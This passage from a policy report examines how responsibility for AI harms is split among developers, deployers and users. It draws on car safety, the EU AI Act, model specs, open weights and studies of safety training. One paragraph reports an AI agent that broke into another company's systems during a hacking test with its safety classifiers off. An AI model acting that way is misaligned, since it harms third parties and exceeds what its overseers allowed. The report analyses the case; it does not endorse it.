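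If the public accepts "user error" as the explanation for an accident, the company avoids the cost of a redesign. Saeri and colleagues add that competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a product to make it safer pays for the delay while most of the benefit goes to others. This is a good reason not to rely on developers' goodwill, and it explains why the experts wanted governments to share the responsibility.

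The best objection is that making developers responsible can also create bad incentives. A company that is held responsible for everything its users do may refuse to answer the nurse's question, or exclude teenagers altogether. Users who expect the company to prevent every harm may also take less care. And even a company that blames its users has a reason to make its product safer, because it can lose them to a safer competitor, although this works only if customers can tell which product is safer. How the law should balance these incentives is a question for the economics of prevention.

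### From blaming drivers to protecting them

Car safety is a familiar case of responsibility moving from users to manufacturers. For much of the twentieth century, American safety campaigns concentrated on bad driving, and people commonly blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". Researchers such as Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash, studied why some people survived crashes that killed others. The difference was often what their bodies hit inside the vehicle. A driver who caused a collision by mistake could be killed by a rigid steering column.

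In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of focusing on drivers' mistakes to avoid redesigning their cars. Congress passed a vehicle safety law the following year. William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the new federal safety agency, looked for ways to reduce injury before, during and after a crash. Carmakers had to fit seat belts, steering columns that absorb the force of an impact and, later, airbags. People kept making mistakes, but the US road death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023.

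Better roads, medical care and drink-driving laws also contributed to this fall. Charles Kahane (2015), in a study for the same agency, tried to isolate the effect of vehicles and estimated that their safety technologies saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. More than half of those lives were saved by seat belts, which protect only people who fasten them. About 14% of Americans did so in 1983, and most began to only after states required it and police enforced the law. The technology that saved the most lives therefore still depended on users, though it took only two seconds to use and they could be fined for not using it.

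The government pushed carmakers to fit 1974 models with a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within a year or so. AI developers could provoke a similar reaction with safeguards that constantly interrupt people who are in no danger.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled out the benefit of new car safety rules. Later research generally found a much smaller effect, but the concern applies to AI too, since people may check a model's output less once they believe the model is safe.

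The comparison with car safety is weakest where harm depends on who is using the product. A padded dashboard protects all users equally and has no disadvantage for any of them, but a refusal to discuss lethal doses may protect one person and obstruct another, such as a nurse or a novelist. Carmakers can also repeat the same crash test, whereas a chatbot's conversations vary too much for any test to cover. The analogy therefore supports some AI safeguards better than others. Training a model to indicate when it lacks an answer is rather like padding the dashboard, because it helps almost everyone who wants reliable information.

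### Whether advice displaces reform

Chater and Loewenstein (2022) make a more general form of Nader's accusation. *The i-frame and the s-frame* distinguishes policies that try to change individual behaviour (the i-frame), such as a leaflet about healthy eating, from those that change the system in which people act (the s-frame), such as a tax on sugar. The two behavioural scientists had long supported i-frame policies and now call this a mistake. They argue that the results were modest and that the attention these policies received drew researchers and governments away from larger reforms. Companies that oppose regulation benefit from this focus on individuals, and some encourage it. BP, for example, promoted the idea that people should calculate their personal carbon footprint.

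The early history of internet safety partly fits this description, since some of the companies that sponsored Magid's booklet also sued to overturn the Senate's indecency law. But they had a serious free speech argument, and their lawsuit is not evidence that the booklet displaced anything.

Experiments provide better evidence. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein reported in 2019 that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. They seemed to hope that the cheap policy could solve the problem without the expensive tax.

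That result counts against treating safe defaults as the systemic alternative to user vigilance, because the measure that weakened support for reform was itself a default, which households could decline. A privacy setting that a teenager can switch off might have the same effect if lawmakers treat it as a substitute for stricter rules. Chater and Loewenstein's argument supports mandatory limits, taxes and liability more than it supports defaults alone.

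Critics reply that individual and systemic measures often work together, as they did with seat belts. A cheap policy with a small effect may still be worth having, especially when a legislature is years away from agreeing on a larger one. The evidence that individual measures displace support for systemic ones is also mixed. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found in 2021 that a focus on personal environmental behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Andreas and Jabakhanji (2023) make a different criticism in *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, attributing behavioural science's wrong turn to neoliberalism.

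Hagmann and colleagues also found that telling people how little the green energy default would achieve, and making the tax seem less costly, restored support for the tax without reducing support for the default. A government that pays for lessons on using chatbots could likewise publish an honest estimate of how much harm the lessons will prevent.

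## The view that responsibility should follow control along the supply chain

Lange thinks that when one company trains a model and another runs the app, each has duties that match what it controls. The third view applies this principle to everyone involved, including employers and users. Each party should be responsible for a risk to the extent that it can know about it and change it. In the case of the 15-year-old, the developer would be responsible for how the model tends to reply when someone mentions self-harm. The app's maker would be responsible for the character it wrote and for failing to refer the girl to help, and she would be responsible for very little.

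Both conditions matter. The girl's phone network could have cut off her connection but knew nothing about the conversation. A researcher who studies companion apps might have known what could go wrong but had no way to change the app. Supporters of this view argue that a duty protects nobody if the party holding it cannot carry it out, and that a party with control has little reason to use it unless it also has a duty.

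### Five layers of human decisions

Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers. The last column applies them to the girl's case.

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | In the girl's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and the developer | What the training rewards | Whether pleasing the user counts as success |
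| 1. Training | The developer | Data, model design and feedback | How the model replies to talk of self-harm |
| 2. Deployment | The deployer | Audience, instructions, safeguards and warnings | The character, the age check and the lack of any referral to help |
| 3. Interaction | The user | What to type, and whether to misuse the system | What she tells the character |
| 4. Continuing care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Whether anyone acts on earlier conversations that went badly |

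Hilbert, who studies communication and data science at the University of California, Davis, points out that training a machine-learning system cannot begin until someone has chosen its goal, and that people make further choices at every later layer. So although nobody chose the words the character sent to the girl, those words resulted from a series of human decisions. On this view, a party's responsibility depends on how specifically it intended the result and on what it knew or should have known.

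Hilbert compares a language model to a die that does damage only when the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer did not choose any particular roll, but it chose the number of sides and could calculate that a streak would happen about once in 1,300 sets of five rolls. (Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for a streak of one particular number but too low for a streak of any of the six.) A clear warning might then be enough to shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling.

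The comparison fits what the developer knows. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert applies that rate to 900 million users and gets about 630,000 people a week. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, but a company that has published this estimate can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. The comparison works less well for the warning, because a person who rolls dice can count to four and stop, while a person who is losing touch with reality may be unable to act on a warning about it.

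Hilbert assigns responsibility by asking the same questions at each layer of the supply chain: whether the party made the choice, whether the choice foreseeably contributed to the harm, and how large the party's share was. In one of his examples of shared control, a user sends a chatbot a prompt about a school shooting, and the chatbot then searches the web for a map of a particular high school and for local gun shops without flagging anything. The company that built the chat interface had cut off the model's access to earlier turns of the conversation. Hilbert puts most of the responsibility on that company, because a model that receives each request in isolation cannot detect the pattern.

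That seems right, but the example also shows that one setting can reduce one risk and increase another. Adam's Law requires operators to switch off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for children, partly because memory can deepen a child's attachment. A deployer that controls memory therefore has to decide which risk matters more for its users, which is a good reason to give the decision to the party that knows who they are.

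The girl's case is harder because the harm depended on both companies' choices. A model that tends to please users may do no harm in a spreadsheet assistant, and the same character might do no harm on a more cautious model. Two judges could agree on every fact, yet one could assign the developer 30% of the responsibility and the other 60%. Hilbert offers no formula for dividing it, and holds the parties jointly responsible when nobody can separate their contributions. His scheme is more useful for working out who should have acted than for dividing blame.

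It does help to show how much depends on the developer. Hilbert cites KORA, a child-safety benchmark on which models' scores for handling emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 8%, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. He concludes that these differences are business choices. The range does suggest that developers can do much better than the worst scores, but the drop from 90% to 77% could also have been an accident of retraining that nobody chose. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.)

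### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns a similar idea into legal duties, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants is a better example here than a companion app, which would usually fall outside this class.

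Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider (the tool's developer) to design the tool so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. According to the engineering association VDE, the provider implements the technical side of oversight, and the deployer assigns people to carry it out.

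Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the employer's duties. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 26*, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must also tell workers about the tool before using it and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the tool is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Reporting matters because the employer will often see a problem before the provider does.

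Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer could do the last of these simply by telling a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts such a use with a chatbot that answers employees' general questions, and warns against treating "It is just a chatbot" as a legal analysis.

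The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it "has clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the developer's terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. The Act also requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, which may secure some of that information.

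Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, but not its customers. The employer would have to train the recruiters who use the ranking tool, but not the applicants.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect on 27 July 2026, weakened the Act's literacy duty. The original wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 4* required companies to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy "to their best extent". Companies now have to take measures that support the development of literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The recitals of the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened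 small ones. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still advises companies to record their training. Its *AI literacy* warns that a lack of literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm.

The omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help a new provider. It added the list of what the original provider must hand over and made failure to cooperate punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

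Most of these duties do not apply yet:

| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in its weaker form |
| Oversight, cooperation and deployer duties for hiring, education and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |

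Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay does not reduce the work companies will eventually have to do. Systems already on the market before the new dates will mostly be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Nobody can yet say, therefore, whether the EU's division of duties prevents harm.

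The new ban on sexual images, which applies from 2 December 2026, divides responsibility more clearly than the older articles. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks adequate safeguards, such as refusal training and filters. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful advertisements therefore does not break the ban, although its supplier may. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so if someone at home makes such an image of a neighbour, that is mainly a matter for criminal law.

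### Oversight in stages

The EU's rules don't specify how closely a deployer should watch a system, or for how long. A pilot in the US state of Utah reduces oversight in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients.

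The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This limit stays the same as the number of patients grows, and it probably prevents more harm than doctors' reviews do, because it rules out the most dangerous mistakes whether or not a doctor is paying attention. Patients do not have to judge the prescription, but they still have to describe their health accurately.

If doctors found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can kill. A deployer that copies this approach should therefore set the length of each stage according to how serious a mistake would be.

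### Defaults inside the model

Developers have built a similar division into their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave and whose instructions should take priority in a conflict. (The Model Spec uses "developers" for what this report calls deployers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.) OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes "a relatively small set of non-overridable rules alongside a larger set of defaults".

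Suppose a company builds a comedy-writing app on one of OpenAI's models. The roast and the bomb in this table are OpenAI's own examples:

| Situation | Whose choice prevails | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has mentioned tone | OpenAI's default | Avoid abusing the user |
| The user asks for a roast, and the company has not forbidden it | The user's | Insult him |
| The company has banned insults because it sells the app to schools | The company's | Decline to roast him |
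| The company has limited the app to comedy, and the user asks for tax advice | The company's | Decline, and stay with comedy |
| The company allows every topic, and the user asks for help making a bomb | OpenAI's fixed rule | Refuse |

The company and the user can both change the default against abuse, but the company can also make it mandatory for the user. Neither can change the rule about bombs.

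OpenAI also varies its rules by age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how the model should handle "relational interactions" with teenagers and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets deployers, which it calls operators, adjust Claude's behaviour within bounds that Anthropic sets, and lets users adjust it further as far as the operator allows. A few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons, apply to everyone. The constitution also gives users some protections that hold whatever the operator's instructions. Claude should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone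 who sincerely asks. If the girl's companion app ran on Claude, its maker could give the character a name and a warm manner but should not be able to stop it from pointing her to help.

These documents describe the companies' aims, which training does not always achieve. A model may stay in character when it should break character, or miss an indirect mention of self-harm. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said, "Not all risks from AI can be mitigated through model behavior alone".

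### When anyone can change the safeguards

This arrangement works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Once the weights are released, whoever runs the model can rewrite its instructions, remove the filters around it or retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot see the conversations or recall the model. If responsibility follows control, most of it should pass to the person running the model. Hilbert agrees that a deployer or user who removes safeguards takes on liability that the developer no longer bears. He adds that open models are also valuable, for example when a closed model refuses legitimate work on safety grounds.

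But the developer alone decided whether to release the weights, and it could foresee that some people would remove the safeguards. It can reasonably be expected to test, before release, how dangerous the model is without them. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which may be harder for others to reverse than a trained habit of refusing. After release it can do very little, so almost all of its responsibility is for decisions it made earlier.

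EU law leaves a gap when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the modifier does not always become the provider of the modified version, and that neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must ensure that smaller changes comply. Under the guidelines' rough test, the modifier becomes the provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so a change that makes a model much more dangerous could fall far below the threshold. The Brussels think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on modifications to high-risk systems and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

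The ban on sexual images uses a better test, based on how much work the misuse requires. A provider is responsible for results that people can reproduce "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer could not defend an open model on the grounds that users had to change one setting, but it would have a stronger case if they had to retrain the model. According to the recitals, the corrections a provider can reasonably make after release depend on how it distributed the system.

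### How divided duties let everyone off

Dividing responsibility lets each party blame someone else. The app's maker can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the character, and both can say the girl's parents should have been watching. The companion apps' reliance on app stores for age checks had the same weakness.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could make this worse. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for something lawful and had no practical way to supervise the agents. The developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the agent's independence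 protects the user, the deployer and the developer from liability. They propose that courts examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of the choices people made when they built and used it.

Hilbert thinks such independence weakens the link to human decisions but doesn't break it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of its hacking ability. The intrusion lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions. Nobody had told the agent to do this, but OpenAI had given it the goal of scoring well and had run it with its safety classifiers switched off. This supports Hilbert's point, but it is an easy case because one company trained the model, deployed it and set the task. When different companies make those choices, each choice may look reasonable on its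 own.

A sensible response is to let duties overlap. If both the developer and the app's maker must check for talk of self-harm, neither can excuse itself by saying the other should have, and the girl still has some protection if one check fails. Lawmakers can also make one party responsible for the safety of the whole system, as Adam's Law does with the operator, and leave that party to demand what it needs from its suppliers. This costs more than giving each task to a single party, and a small app maker may have little power to demand anything from a large developer.

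### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. In her 2019 paper of that name, she discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation and displays that had confused them.

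A later accident roughly fits her description. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to intervene, and Uber had given her that job.

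An office worker can end up in the same position. Suppose a recruiter has two hours to approve an AI's ranking of 300 job applicants, or 24 seconds for each. If the ranking turns out to discriminate against older women, her employer can truthfully say that a human reviewed every decision. Article 26 should prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee a system have training, authority and support. But IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Hilbert's scheme carries a similar risk because it requires end users, among others, to watch for harm once a system is in use, and they are often the least able to change it.

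Assigning responsibility by control requires an accurate account of who had control. When a recruiter reviews applications ranked by an AI tool, her employer can measure her control by slipping applications with known ranking errors into her pile and counting how many she catches. If she and her colleagues miss most of them, the people who bought the tool and set the pace of work had more control over the outcome than she did.

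## Whether education, warnings and approval prompts make users safer

An employer who slips known errors into a recruiter's pile is testing the recruiter's vigilance. Researchers have run much larger experiments on schoolchildren, hospital staff and programmers, and the results depend a good deal on whether they measured what people knew or what they did.

### What children learn from internet safety lessons

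For *Interventions for Children, Youth, and Parents to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse* (2009), Mishna, Cook and colleagues searched for studies that compared children who had taken part in an internet safety programme with children who had not, and found only three that met their standards.

The largest study tested i-SAFE, an American course of five lessons for pupils aged about 10 to 14. Mishna and colleagues expressed the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Knowledge of internet safety rose by 0.88 among pupils who took the course and by 0.10 among those who did not. Inappropriate behaviour, such as looking at unsuitable websites or telling a friend a password, fell almost as much among pupils who did not take the course (0.14) as among those who did (0.16).

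Another study tested Missing, a Canadian computer game in which pupils play a police officer searching for a teenager lured from home by an online predator. About three weeks later, pupils who had played were emailing strangers a little less than before, but so were those who had not, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The remaining study, of an anti-bullying course, was too small to be informative.

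These studies could have missed some benefits. They compared existing classes instead of assigning pupils at random, and six of the eight schools in the Missing study had both kinds of class, so players may have told their friends what they had learned. But a later review of nine programmes against online child sexual abuse also found that children knew more about online safety afterwards and did not significantly change their risky behaviour.

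Researchers tested Google's Be Internet Awesome course more strictly. For the 2018–19 school year, they randomly assigned American schools to teach the course or wait until the study ended. The course's five lessons cover sharing information, spotting fakes, protecting passwords, being kind and asking for help. The final comparison included 1,072 pupils aged about 9 to 12, from seven schools that taught the course and seven that did not. The pupils answered the same questions before the lessons and about two to three months afterwards.

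| What the researchers measured | Pupils who took the course, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | About twice the odds of knowing what "catfishing" and "digital footprint" mean and how to recognise a safe website; no significant difference on "hacker" or "trolling" |
| Confidence | More likely to say they knew what to do if someone was mean to them or something upset them |
| Privacy | No significant difference in checking settings, keeping posts private or thinking about who might see a post |
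| Asking a parent for help | No significant difference |
| Harassing others | No significant difference, though the odds were higher among pupils who took the course |
| Civility | A slightly higher score, which could be chance |

The pupils clearly learned some facts and remembered them. The gain in confidence is less certain, because the researchers tested about fifteen outcomes and both results on confidence only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance. Even if the course were useless, roughly one result in twenty would look significant by chance. A child who feels more able to handle a problem, but is no better at it, also isn't obviously safer.

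The results on behaviour are not conclusive either. Many pupils did not yet post anything online, so some of the privacy questions had as few as 487 usable answers, and two of the comparison schools taught their own internet safety lessons. The trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

One trial even suggests that lessons can make children's behaviour riskier. *The Effectiveness of an Intervention to Promote Awareness* (Schilder, Brusselaers and Bogaerts, 2016) tested a short course in Belgian schools. Children became more aware of online risks, and some of that awareness lasted four months, but by then they reported more risky behaviour than children who had not taken the course. They may have taken more risks, or only become better at recognising and admitting them. *A systematic review of school‐based interventions to promote digital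 resilience in children* (Halliwell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) gave the trial a quality score of zero, so it is poor evidence that lessons do harm.

Their own review, of 15 school programmes, is more encouraging than the older ones. Most programmes successfully taught children to recognise online risks, and most of those that taught children to manage risks were effective too. Several had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Few programmes taught children how to recover after something went wrong. That is a serious omission, because a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds have seen "worrying" or "nasty" content online, and only 23% of parents say their children talk to them about such things.

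### Lessons that worked in other fields

Drug education in American schools in the 1970s mostly warned pupils about the dangers, and evaluators eventually judged it largely ineffective. Later programmes that drew on the evaluators' research did better. To find out what successful programmes had in common, Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2014), in *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education*, examined 31 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, on subjects including drugs, bullying, risky sex and delinquency.

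Programmes in which pupils practised a skill, for example through role-play, beat lectures in 12 of the 13 meta-analyses that compared them. Single sessions did worse than longer programmes in all three comparisons, although going beyond about a dozen sessions usually made no difference. Only two meta-analyses covered police officers as teachers, and neither found them more effective than other teachers. Very little evidence therefore supported a single talk by a police officer, which was then a common way to teach internet safety in America.

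The World Health Organization's *What works to prevent violence against children online?* (2022) recommends much the same approach for online safety, with several sessions, interaction among young people, and the involvement of parents. The evidence for involving parents is weaker than for the other two. Jones and colleagues found that it improved results in two of seven meta-analyses, made no significant difference in four, and was associated with worse results in one.

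Lessons about offline sexual abuse have some of the best results. *Effective Components of School-Based Prevention Programs for Child Abuse* cites a meta-analysis in which such lessons improved children's protective behaviour by 0.96 standard deviations. It also cites a study of young women in which those who had never had such lessons had about twice the odds of having been sexually abused as children. This study is unusual because it measured the harm itself. But the women were not randomly assigned to lessons, and the schools and families that provided lessons may have protected them in other ways.

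Finkelhor, Walsh and colleagues, in *Youth Internet Safety Education*, conclude that schools should teach online safety within established programmes. They cite a meta-analysis in which education reduced cyberbullying perpetration by 10% to 15%, mostly through programmes that dealt with bullying in general. More recent evidence is less favourable. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions to decrease cyberbullying perpetration*, which covers the Asia-Pacific region, reports a small reduction that was not statistically significant. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* reports that programmes encouraging pupils to step in when they see bullying reduced offline bullying but had no significant overall effect on cyberbullying perpetration.

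Finkelhor and colleagues make a stronger case against warnings about strangers. A rule against meeting people from the internet assumes that the child will think of the other person as a stranger, but she may not after weeks of friendly messages. The researchers would rather help teenagers judge whether someone cares about them or is exploiting them. Similarly, a warning about companion chatbots could fail because a 15-year-old who talks to the same character every night may regard it as a friend.

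### A phishing trial with nearly 20,000 employees

Adults get safety lessons at work too, most often about phishing, which means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial of this method in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. The trial covered 19,789 employees and used ten different fake emails.

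The provider randomly assigned staff to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and this training was either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, making trained employees 9.5% less likely to click. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy. The click rate for the holiday email was 30% to 32% in the trained groups and 31% in the control group. After eight months, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

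A reduction of this size does little to protect the hospital, because an attacker may need only one person's password. If training cuts the number of people a good fake would fool from 300 to 283, the attacker still gets in.

The effect was small partly because employees usually didn't finish the training. They completed only 24% of sessions and, depending on the version, closed the page immediately in 37% to 51%. This probably explains why earlier laboratory studies had much more positive results. Their participants were volunteers who had set aside time, in one case about 15 minutes, while the hospital's employees were trying to work.

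Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who saw one but didn't finish it. The trial assigned exercises at random, but employees decided whether to finish them, so the exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues find some support for a real benefit in the results for the plain advice pages. People who completed those did no better than people who didn't, although carefulness should have made a difference there too. That argument is reasonable, but answering every question in an exercise takes more effort than clicking a button at the bottom of a page, so the people who finished exercises may have been more careful than those who completed the advice pages.

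Staff also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and whether they clicked. This comparison would miss a benefit that stayed constant all year, but earlier studies suggest that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

Other large trials are no more favourable. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked on phishing links more often than those who did not. In their smaller trial, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff about the consequences of failing again. The useful part of phishing training may therefore be the reminder that phishing exists, which an employer could give in a brief message.

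### When ignoring advice is rational

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2009 that people who reject security advice are often making a sensible decision. Following the advice takes every user some effort every day, but only a few would have suffered the attack, and the advice would not have saved all of them. Banks also refund many victims of fraud, so even a user who is attacked may lose little.

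Herley estimated what it would cost users to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He assumed that 180 million American adults were online and that their time was worth twice the minimum wage. If each of them spent one minute a day checking, the time would be worth about $16 billion a year, more than a hundred times his estimate of all direct losses from phishing. Even if the checks prevented all of those losses, they would cost users more than they saved.

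He made a related point about browser warnings. Warnings about a website's security certificate were almost always false alarms, so people who clicked through and came to no harm were correctly learning that the warnings were usually wrong.

His figures are old, and an average hides the few people who lose their savings. More importantly, the person who ignores the advice may not be the one who suffers. American healthcare organisations reported 460 ransomware incidents in 2023, and an attack that begins with one employee's click can disrupt treatment for thousands of patients. Checking every link may not be worth the employee's time, even though her click could be disastrous for the hospital. That gives the hospital a reason to make a stolen password less useful, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity, since repeating the advice doesn't reduce the time it takes to follow.

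Herley's argument is about the effort of following advice, so it counts much less against advice that is easy to follow, such as fastening a seat belt or choosing a safer setting once. It counts most against advice to stay alert at all times, which is roughly what a chatbot's user gets from a standing notice that AI can make mistakes.

### Warnings about AI's mistakes

A warning can help people who are already looking for errors. In 2024, Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues asked 419 people to judge answers from a language model, some of which contained invented details. People who first read a warning about invented details were better at spotting them, and did not become noticeably more suspicious of true answers. But the participants' only task was to judge the answers. Someone trying to finish a report on deadline has other things to think about, as the hospital's employees did.

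Developers may also have come to rely less on warnings. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of language models' answers to health questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to less than 1% by 2025. It is unclear how much protection users lost, since they might have learned to skip a disclaimer that appeared on every answer.

How a model presents an answer probably matters more than a general notice. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely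 more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. In both experiments, people were more discerning when the answer itself contained a useful clue, and the developer decides whether to provide one.

The other common proposal is to teach people about AI, and the EU's literacy duty is based on the assumption that this helps. Some evidence suggests that it may not. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave people 20 questions from an American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, and lessons in which people practise finding mistakes might help more than general knowledge does. But the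 finding resembles the possible problem with Google's course for children, which may have increased their confidence more than their skill.

People also tend to think of the failures they can see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot. About half read only a description of an ordinary task, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and had to name something that could go wrong. Poor output came up in 28% of their answers and made-up information in 27%. Very few mentioned failures that begin with the company, such as collecting data improperly or not being open about what a model cannot do.

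These answers show only what came to mind, so someone who mentioned a wrong recipe may also be aware of privacy problems. The sample was also unusual, since 93% already used generative AI, and the survey did not test whether people notice errors in practice. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a cook can see that a recipe contains nuts but can't tell from it what data the company trained the model on or how thoroughly it tested the product.

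Education could make people more aware of these hidden failures, but they could still do little about them except avoid the product or demand regulation. Many of Li and colleagues' participants seem to have recognised this. Asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 49% named governments or regulators, 47% AI companies and 12% users.

### Approval fatigue

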